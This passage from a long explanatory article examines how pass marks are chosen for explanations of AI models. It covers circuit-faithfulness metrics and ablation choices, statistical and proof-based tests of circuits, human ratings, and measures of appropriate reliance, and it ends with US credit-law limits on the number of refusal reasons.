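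| Fully ablated model | Calculation | Recovered | With a pass mark of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 / 3.5 | 89% | Pass |
| 2.0 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 80% | Fail |

The circuit's score is the same in both rows. The verdict changes because a gentler ablation leaves more of the behaviour intact, so the circuit has less to recover and a shortfall of 0.4 is a larger share of it. Simply dividing 3.6 by 4.0, as Wang and colleagues did with their scores, would give 90%.

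In practice, a different ablation would usually change the circuit's score too, because the circuit receives different replacement values from the components around it. If the circuit's score rose from 3.6 to 3.7 under the gentler ablation, it would recover exactly 85%. A team can't use the old scores to calculate the effect of a different ablation, so it has to repeat the experiment.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier works and found that no two were the same. They then retested some of the published circuits with other methods to see how much the choice of method matters.

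One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component mean-ablated, the model named the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With every component resample-ablated, it was never right, because the replacement outputs came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy also fell to zero. The original study's purpose was only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that both the baseline and the circuit's score can depend on the ablation method.

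For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues found that:

- ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes;
- resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes;
- ablating at every position in the sentence gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit said a head wasn't needed;
- averaging over more sentences for the mean ablation raised the score.

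Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues tested the edges at those positions, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. A score of 120% is as far from the full model's behaviour as a score of 80%, so a pass mark needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

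The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 6.0 on one sentence and 1.0 on another, and the circuit scores 4.8 and 1.2. Dividing the average scores gives 3.0/3.5, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 80% and 120%, which average to 100% even though the circuit's score is off by 20% on each sentence. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher figures for the real circuit. The percentages for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

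Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a researcher who defines a circuit by its edges should ablate edges. But Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation because "the ablation partly determines the task". They show this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves it intact, since positions are the same in every text, so the edge isn't needed. Both circuits are right, but for different tasks, because only the first has to work out the positions.

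For GPT-2, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit is supposed to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, while mean ablation is appropriate if the circuit only has to explain which of the two names the model predicts. A pass mark of 85% set for the first task can't simply be applied to the second.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

One alternative to a fixed percentage is to ask whether the circuit's score could be due to chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests and two more flexible ones. The strict tests are:

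- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's score should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these to six published circuits. Two belonged to transformers built from known programs, so their true circuits were known for certain. The others were the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, a circuit that completes Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

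| Test | Two built from programs | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The indirect-object circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although Wang and colleagues had found that every head in it mattered. Wang and colleagues removed heads and could choose a favourable set K, whereas Shi and colleagues removed individual edges. They could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness, and about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit.

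The strict tests depend on several arbitrary numbers. In the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues allow the circuit's chance of beating the model to differ from 50% by up to 10 points. A circuit passes unless the data show that its chance is outside this range, so testing it on fewer prompts makes passing easier. If the true chance is 65%, the circuit would pass a simple version of the test about 96% of the time with 20 prompts, but only about 5% of the time with 1,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

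The equivalence test also ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that scores 3.99 on every prompt where the model scores 4.00 would fail, because its score is always lower. One that scores 0 on half the prompts and 8 on the other half would pass. Few people would prefer the second circuit, so a team using this test should also look at the size of the errors.

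The flexible tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at a significance level of 0.05. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass. The partial necessity test requires that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

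These tests are harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so their scores aren't due to luck. But a random circuit of that size is still missing a tenth of the edges, probably including some important ones. The comparison also doesn't show how faithful a circuit has to be for any particular use.

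### Replacing only what the explanation says is irrelevant

A circuit that passes all these tests may still be explained wrongly. A researcher can find the right heads but misunderstand what they do, and ablating the other heads won't reveal the mistake.

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test an explanation. Researchers work out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, swap them, and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if someone claims that a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its output on 4 with its output on 18 should have no effect.

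Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on two groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit. They believed these heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Taking the heads' outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the next group of heads. Changing the position signal had at least 88% of that effect. This is much better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's overall score of 87%, because a wrong account of these heads would probably have failed this check.

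Redwood Research measured the result as the percentage of the model's performance that remains after the swaps, so researchers still have to choose a pass mark. They also have to decide how specific an explanation must be. "This head passes on a position" permits fewer swaps than "this head does nothing relevant", but more than an explanation that gives the exact numbers. A vague explanation like the first can pass because it rules out very little. The full method also takes a lot of compute, because it treats every path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

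### Grading an explanation by a proof

Each of these experiments uses a sample of texts, so a circuit could still fail on an untested text. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

Such a proof needs no explanation if one can run the model on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The result is exact, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this method. An explanation can shorten the proof. If the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a researcher can check these two steps separately instead of testing every combination.

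*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a way to grade explanations. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that uses the model's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The explanation is better if this minimum is close to the true accuracy and the program needs few computing steps. Errors in the explanation lead to more steps or a lower minimum, because the program has to allow for them.

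The grade therefore has two parts, the accuracy proved and the length of the proof, and the method gives no rule for weighing one against the other. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 99%. One explanation gives a million-step proof that the accuracy is at least 95%, and another gives a ten-thousand-step proof that it is at least 80%. The first suits someone who needs a guarantee, and the second may show more understanding per step, but neither is better on both measures.

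The method has also worked only on toy models so far. A major obstacle is small, patternless errors, which an explanation can't summarise. If ten components can each be off by 0.1, a proof has to assume that all the errors point the same way and add up to 1.0, even though they would usually partly cancel out. In a large model, the guarantee could easily become too loose to be useful. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for a guarantee about typical cases.

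### Scoring circuits of every size

Faithfulness usually improves as a circuit grows, so researchers comparing circuit-finding methods have to decide how large the circuits may be. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), scores each method across several circuit sizes. Researchers submit either the circuits themselves or a ranking of the components from which to build them, and the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The benchmark also fixes the alternative texts used for resampling, so teams can't improve their scores by choosing their own.

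This allows a fairer comparison than a single cut-off. According to *MIB*, methods that estimate each component's effect or learn which components to switch off did best at locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition using the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

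Someone who has to accept or reject one circuit needs a size and a score. Suppose method A recovers 60% of the behaviour at every size, while method B recovers 20% over the smaller half of the range and 100% over the larger half. Both have the same area under the curve of recovered behaviour against circuit size. A person who can only study a small circuit should use A, and one who needs at least 95% should use B.

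Even a faithfulness score at a known circuit size applies only to the texts tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for the indirect-object task, each containing 5% of the model's edges. With one discovery method, a circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with extra filler scored higher on the two-person sentences, at 0.33. These scores are all low, so 5% was probably too few edges for this method. The paper also plots faithfulness across circuit sizes, which makes it easier to see whether a larger circuit would help.

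The benchmarks mostly test whether a method finds the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that very little work tests explanations of what those components do, and proposes a benchmark for such explanations. A high score for finding the right components is not enough if the reader wants to know how the model reaches its answer.

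### How Anthropic chose the size of its graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to explain single outputs of Anthropic's models. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that reproduce what those layers compute. The graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output. It also includes "error nodes" for the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

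Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from something other than errors, so it gives partial credit. (Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a different quantity.) The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. If a path has three steps and 80% of the input at each step is free of errors, completeness is 0.80, but replacement is only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

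Whether an explanation is accepted can depend on which score a team uses. For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A simpler design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Both would pass a completeness threshold of 0.75, but only the cross-layer transcoder would pass a replacement threshold of 0.5.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. The pruning threshold is roughly the share of the total influence they keep. They give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

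| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, or about 0.4 percentage points per node. The next 82 nodes add about 0.16 points each, and the 99 after that only 0.04. The gain per node falls steadily, but the table has no obvious stopping point. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, so the limit comes mainly from how much a reader can take in.

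Readers often see even less than the pruned graph, because the published diagrams group similar features together and leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so a completeness of 0.70 for the graph doesn't establish how complete the diagram is.

Completeness also can't show that the original model works the same way as its replacement. To check this, the researchers switched off features in the original model across 20 prompts and found that the effect on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses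 to test one at a time.

### How OpenAI fixed the performance of its circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) fixed how well a circuit had to perform and let its size vary. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 while mean-ablating everything outside it.

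One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15).

Their main finding holds at targets other than 0.15. When they varied the target, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller, at any given loss, than circuits in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. A stricter target requires more edges, so the size of each circuit depends on the target chosen.

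A fixed loss target is a flawed measure of faithfulness because it compares the circuit's output with the right answer rather than with the model's output. If the full model had a loss of 0.02, a circuit could meet the target while performing much worse than the model. If the model often made a certain mistake, a circuit that avoided it would score better despite being a worse explanation. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing the circuit severely damaged performance. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and consider some variant of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence.

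They had better evidence for one other circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, because their explanation predicted a failure that nobody had built into the test. According to their explanation, the circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. When they gave the complete model longer nested lists, it did start to close them with too few brackets, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues had used their circuit in a similar way to find that adding a second mention of "Mary" made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues admit that one could have found these examples without the circuit.

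For someone who wants to know when a model will fail, a successful prediction of this kind is more useful than raising recovered behaviour from 85% to 90%. But it's harder to set a pass mark for predictions, because there is no standard list of those an explanation should make.

These models are also a favourable case. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each have a clear meaning, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. It also points out that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a circuit that passes on one task may explain only part of what its weights do.

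### When several explanations pass

A stricter threshold would help if it eventually left only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation and check which ones met the field's criteria.

They found that different circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and that a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. When they started from an algorithm instead, several algorithms matched the network's internal states under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

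Behaviour alone can't show which procedure a network uses. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures use different intermediate steps but agree on all four possible inputs, so both recover 100% of the behaviour. Researchers would normally look inside the network to find out which one it uses, but Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't always produce a single answer either.

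Their networks were tiny. A larger model with a more complicated task might rule out more of the alternative explanations, but it also has far more components from which to build them, and nobody can list all the candidates to check. The problem would remain even if every training run produced the same SAE features, because here the network is fixed and only the explanation varies.

An engineer who wants to predict what the model will do on similar inputs can use any of the explanations, since they all make the same predictions there. If she plans to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling a circuit, she needs to know whether another circuit can take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. Whatever percentage of the behaviour the circuit recovers on its own, she should disable it in the full model and check that the behaviour disappears.

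## How human judgement enters the threshold

An engineer can test a circuit by disabling it, but no experiment on the model can show whether an explanation is good enough for its reader. Researchers assess that by asking people to rate explanations or by observing how people use them. Both methods produce a score, but someone still has to choose the minimum acceptable score.

### A system that withholds poorly explained predictions

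*Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, by Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, describes REX, a system with an explicit threshold. REX passes a case to a person when the explanation is poor, because a model can be confident and correct for the wrong reasons. Many other systems pass a case on when the model is unsure of its prediction.

For each case, REX gives the explanation a quality score φ and compares it with a threshold τ (tau):

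- If φ < τ, REX withholds the prediction and the explanation, and a person decides.
- Otherwise, REX shows both.

The score comes from a small classifier trained on explanations labelled good or poor. Its inputs are the explanation's importance scores and its measured faithfulness and stability.

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set τ. One is to choose a rejection rate that the people who take over the rejected cases can handle. If a bank's staff can review 50 of every 1,000 loan applications, τ is the score that 5% of explanations fall below. The other is to set the rejection rate equal to the share of poor explanations in the training data.

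The first is practical but has little to do with quality. A bank could raise τ after hiring more staff, even if its explanations had not changed. The second depends on quality only through the labels, so whoever decides what counts as "poor" also sets the threshold.

Matching the two shares also makes both kinds of error equally common. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are poor and REX withholds 200. If 150 of those withheld are poor, the other 50 are good, and 50 poor ones reach users. This is reasonable if both errors are equally harmful. In a hospital, a misleading explanation could do far more harm than an unnecessary review, which would justify a higher τ.

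### How the benchmarks define "poor"

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX on five datasets with simulated judgements. An explanation counted as good only if it passed on faithfulness, stability and plausibility. For faithfulness and stability, they labelled the worst 10% of explanations poor.

Rejecting the lowest-scoring 10% of explanations fixes the failure rate before anyone computes a score. The rate would stay at 10% even if a new method doubled the faithfulness of every explanation, or if every explanation were terrible.

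A team can also make its requirement much stricter just by adding criteria. If 10% of explanations fail each of three independent criteria, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) fail at least one. That share would be 10% if the same explanations failed all three, and 30% if none failed more than one.

REX sets a separate cut-off for plausibility. Between 27% and 60% of explanations were poor, depending on the dataset, with the highest rate on a sleep dataset. Faithfulness and stability can account for at most 20 percentage points of that 60%, so at least 40% of the explanations for the sleep dataset must have failed on plausibility.

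To simulate a reader's view of plausibility, the researchers listed inputs that a sensible explanation should use or ignore. An explanation passed if it treated more than half of them as expected. For Adult, a dataset of census records, the list was sex, race and native country, all of which should have zero importance. An explanation that gave weight to race but not the other two would get two of the three right and pass. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the list was just sex and race. An explanation that gave weight to race but not sex would get only one of the two right and fail.

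The plausibility rule can also reject a faithful explanation. If a model uses race, a faithful explanation has to show it. Withholding the prediction is sensible in that case, but the fault lies with the model. An auditor looking for discrimination would need the explanations that REX withholds, so a company using such a system should keep them.

REX still did better than its competitors at cut-offs of both 5% and 20%, so that result doesn't help anyone choose between the two cut-offs. If faithfulness and stability are independent, about 10% of explanations fail at least one of them at the 5% cut-off, and 36% do at the 20% cut-off.

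### How one answer changes the verdict

Stradiotti and colleagues tested explanations with people, using a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot in football. The model has five inputs, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. They recruited 175 people who watch and play football. Each person rated 30 explanations, and each of the 1,050 explanations received five ratings.

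Participants said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistent the explanation was with how they would explain the prediction themselves. This measures plausibility, because they could see the players' positions but not what the model computed. An explanation with an average below 3 counted as poor. These invented ratings show how little it takes to change the result:

| Five ratings | Average | Verdict |
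|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | Good |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 | Poor |
| 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 3.0 | Good |
| 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.8 | Poor |

In each pair, one person's answer differs by one point.

The result also depends on which people the team asks. Suppose that 40% of all football fans would rate an explanation 4, 30% would rate it 3 and 30% would rate it 2. The average over all fans is 3.1, so the explanation should pass, but five randomly chosen fans would fail it about 30% of the time. Even with 100 fans, it would fail about 10% of the time. The team could avoid some of these errors by adding a third verdict, "undecided", for averages close to 3.

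A rating of 3 is also hard to interpret. Some participants gave every explanation the same score, typically a 3, and the researchers excluded them because they seemed unable or unwilling to tell explanations apart. An occasional 3 from one of the remaining participants could equally mean "I don't know", but five 3s are enough for an explanation to pass.

After these and other exclusions, 149 participants remained. The researchers then removed explanations on which people disagreed strongly, defined as a standard deviation above 1.25, which left 718 of the 1,050. This filter also depends on a less obvious choice, the formula for standard deviation. An explanation rated 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would be kept under the formula that divides by the number of ratings, which gives 1.17, but removed under the usual sample formula, which divides by one less and gives 1.30.

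Removing disputed explanations gives a classifier cleaner training examples, but a deployed system will still encounter disputed explanations and have to show or withhold each one.

Raters can also disagree because they need different things from an explanation. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, argue that an explanation's quality can be judged only for a particular group of readers. If half the raters are doctors who give an explanation 5 and half are patients who give it 1, the average is 3 and it passes, although it is useless to the patients. The filter for disagreement would remove the explanation, and nobody would learn that it suits doctors. A separate threshold for each group would show that it works for doctors but not for patients.

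### How well REX learned people's judgements

On the football ratings, REX ranked good explanations above poor ones with an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. The four competing methods scored between 0.39 and 0.53. With the simulated labels, REX's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the five datasets.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 explanations are poor and REX withholds 200. If the scores of good and poor explanations are normally distributed with the same spread, REX would catch about 150 of the poor ones at an AUROC of 0.94, which it reached on Adult. At 0.64 it would catch about 65, and the other 135 would reach users. Withholding 200 at random would catch 40. REX therefore predicts people's judgements better than chance, but a user shouldn't assume that most people would accept an explanation it shows.

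The simulated labels are easier to learn because they follow fixed rules, and REX receives all the numbers those rules use. The football ratings follow no such rules, and asking only five people adds noise that limits how well any classifier can do. More ratings per explanation would help show how much of the shortfall is due to REX.

Stradiotti and colleagues also used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge plausibility on the five datasets. They prompted it to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 using its knowledge of the subject and to ignore the prediction. With this judge, REX's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. Switching from the fixed rules to the language model lowered the AUROC on COMPAS from 0.99 to 0.70.

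These figures show how well REX can learn Llama's ratings, but not whether those ratings match people's, because the human ratings covered only the football explanations. Paulo and colleagues compared a language-model judge's scores for feature descriptions with human ratings more directly, but the correlations were moderate, so the two could often disagree near a cut-off.

Asking one language model the same question several times doesn't produce independent ratings. If Llama wrongly classes an input as irrelevant, it may well give the same correct explanation a low rating all five times. The ratings would then agree closely and pass any filter for disagreement. A team that wants to use a language model as its judge should first have people rate a sample of the same explanations, including many with scores close to the threshold.

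### Why ratings can't establish faithfulness

Schuff and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a user sees a convincing explanation of a system's decision. Someone then replaces the system with another that reaches the decision differently, but leaves the explanation unchanged. The explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful. A user who sees only the explanation has no reason to change her rating, so even a very high pass mark for ratings can't detect the replacement.

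Ratings are also unreliable evidence that an explanation helps. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people trusted one of two decision-support systems more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other, so a threshold on ratings could have led to the wrong choice. Schuff and colleagues add that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. A minimum rating can therefore be a reasonable extra requirement, as long as it doesn't replace a test of performance.

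Schuff and colleagues asked whether automatic scores can replace human ratings. They examined systems that answer questions and mark the sentences supporting each answer. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how well their answers and sentences match those chosen by human annotators. They had 75 people rate the output of ten of these systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5.

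The relation also seemed to weaken over time. For systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The study had only ten real systems, so each period covered very few and the decline could be partly chance. If Schuff and colleagues are right, anyone who sets a threshold on an automatic score needs to compare that score with human ratings again from time to time, even if the first comparison was favourable.

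### Reported and observed understanding

People can also believe they understand a model when they don't. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report from a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, recommends measuring both reported and observed understanding. For reported understanding, participants say how far they agree with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave". For observed understanding, they answer questions that reveal whether their picture of the model is correct.

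Comparing people's reported understanding with how well they predict the model's decisions can change whether an explanation passes. Suppose loan officers rate their understanding at 4.5 out of 5 but correctly predict the model's decision on only 12 of 20 new applications. Their rating would pass a threshold of 4, although guessing would get about 10 right if the model approves half of the applications. This gap matters because, according to the Dagstuhl report, overconfident people may use a system too much and underconfident people too little.

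The questions should match what the reader needs to do. The report compares a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works inside and can repair it. An officer who only applies the model's decisions might need to predict them, while a developer has to know why the model made a mistake. The report recommends analysing the questions separately instead of adding up the correct answers. An officer could get 18 of 20 questions right and miss the two about cases where the model is unreliable.

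### The case for appropriate trust

Löfström and colleagues want researchers to compare explanation methods by appropriate trust, meaning whether users follow the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Satisfaction, curiosity and prior expectations are hard to compare across studies, but they all affect how users understand the system and therefore how they act. Löfström and colleagues argue that users' actions are objective enough to compare.

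It also separates trust from gullibility. An explanation that persuades people to accept every prediction produces high trust, but their trust isn't appropriate unless the model is always right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, likewise warn that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. (Many papers say "appropriate reliance" when they mean the behaviour, and keep "trust" for the attitude.)

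A single percentage can still mislead. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, someone who accepts every prediction without looking acts correctly 90% of the time. Someone who rejects eight of the ten wrong predictions, but also 15 of the right ones, acts correctly 83% of the time. With a pass mark of 85%, the first person would pass and the second would fail, although only the second can tell right predictions from wrong ones. A team should therefore set separate minimums for following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones.

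Researchers also classify the same behaviour differently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three definitions, which differ in whether they consider what the person would have decided without advice:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
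| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not classified | Beneficial under-reliance |

Suppose a doctor and an AI agree on the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases. In another 20, only the AI is right, and the doctor switches to its answer in eight. In the last ten, only the doctor is right, and she keeps her answer in seven. On the traditional view, her reliance is appropriate in 85% of cases. The appropriateness view excludes the 70 cases of agreement, so she correctly relied on the AI in 40% of the cases where only it was right, and on herself in 70% of the cases where only she was right. She would meet an 80% threshold on the first measure and miss it on the other two, so the threshold needs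 to specify which measure it applies to.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so even a well-supported threshold from this research might not apply to experienced doctors or loan officers.

### Whether appropriate trust is well defined

A more basic objection is that, under the usual definition, whether someone relied on an AI too much depends on luck. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, explained the problem in the comments on her blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023). Someone may follow an AI because she correctly judges that it is more likely to be right than she is. If the AI is then wrong, most researchers would say that she relied on it too much, even though she made the best decision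 she could with what she knew.

This limits how high a threshold can be set. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases of a certain kind, a doctor alone is right in 60%, and nothing available to her shows which cases the AI gets wrong. Her best strategy is to always follow the AI, which gives her a score of 80% for appropriate trust. No one could reliably reach a pass mark of 90%, however good the explanations were.

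*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hullman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests that she should follow the AI more often. But in several such experiments, most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she should follow it less.

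Their solution is to separate how often someone follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own first answer:

γ = P(final decision = AI's advice, given that the AI and the person disagree)

A person's reliance on an AI can be judged by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this ideal decision-maker would follow the AI.

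In an invented example, a loan officer and an AI disagree on 100 applications, and each time exactly one of them is right. The AI is right in 90% of the 60 straightforward cases and 30% of the 40 unusual ones. The best strategy is to follow the AI only in the straightforward cases, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. The officer instead follows it in 50 of the straightforward cases and 30 of the unusual ones, or 80% overall.

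| Decision-maker | Expected correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 34 |
| AI alone | 66 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 82 |
| Ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI 80 times | 74 |
| Officer with AI | 62 |

The possible gain from combining the officer and the AI is 82 − 66, or 16 decisions. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of this gain:

- Reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely: (82 − 74) / 16 = 0.50
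- Discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases: (74 − 62) / 16 = 0.75

The officer follows the AI too often, but she loses more by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Telling her how accurate the AI is overall might reduce the loss from following it too often. To choose cases better, she needs help recognising unusual applications, which an explanation could provide. A bank could require explanations to bring the loss from choosing the wrong cases, called the discrimination loss, below, say, 0.25.

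The benchmark also limits what one can credit to an explanation. Guo and colleagues point out that explanations wouldn't change the ideal decision-maker's choices, because she already uses all the useful information in the application and the AI's advice. Explanations can only bring real people's decisions closer to hers. To measure this, researchers have to know the right answer in each case and record what people answer before seeing the advice. This is difficult for loans because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

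Results also depend on how much effort people make. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler than the task and when a correct answer earned more money. A set of explanations could therefore fail a test with poorly paid volunteers and pass with professionals who have more at stake, or the reverse if the professionals are short of time. A threshold for reliance should come from a test under conditions close to actual use.

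Reliance is the wrong thing to measure for some uses, such as auditing. According to the Dagstuhl report, an auditor needs to understand the system, and the explanations should be faithful and stable and cover as many cases as possible. The auditor's job is to judge the system rather than follow its advice, so how well people perform with that advice isn't relevant.

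## What laws, regulators and standards require

Lawmakers rarely set a minimum quality for explanations. Most laws and standards on explanations include a criterion, such as accuracy, but not a way to measure it or a number that the measure has to reach.

### Four reasons for refusing credit

One of the few numbers comes from US credit law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused applicants a right to know the lender's principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*) states that giving more than four reasons "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

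This names a criterion (helpfulness), a measure (the number of reasons) and a number (four). But it is advice, so a lender that gives five reasons doesn't break any rule. It may even have to give five, because the commentary also forbids leaving out a principal reason. The commentary doesn't define "principal", so a lender that wants a short letter could treat the fifth reason as minor.

The commentary cites no evidence for choosing four, though the number roughly fits the memory research discussed earlier. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also uses four. It requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit report. That exception is unrelated to how much people can take in. Lenders must still give the reasons for the refusal, so an applicant could get nine items in all, made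 up of four reasons and five factors.

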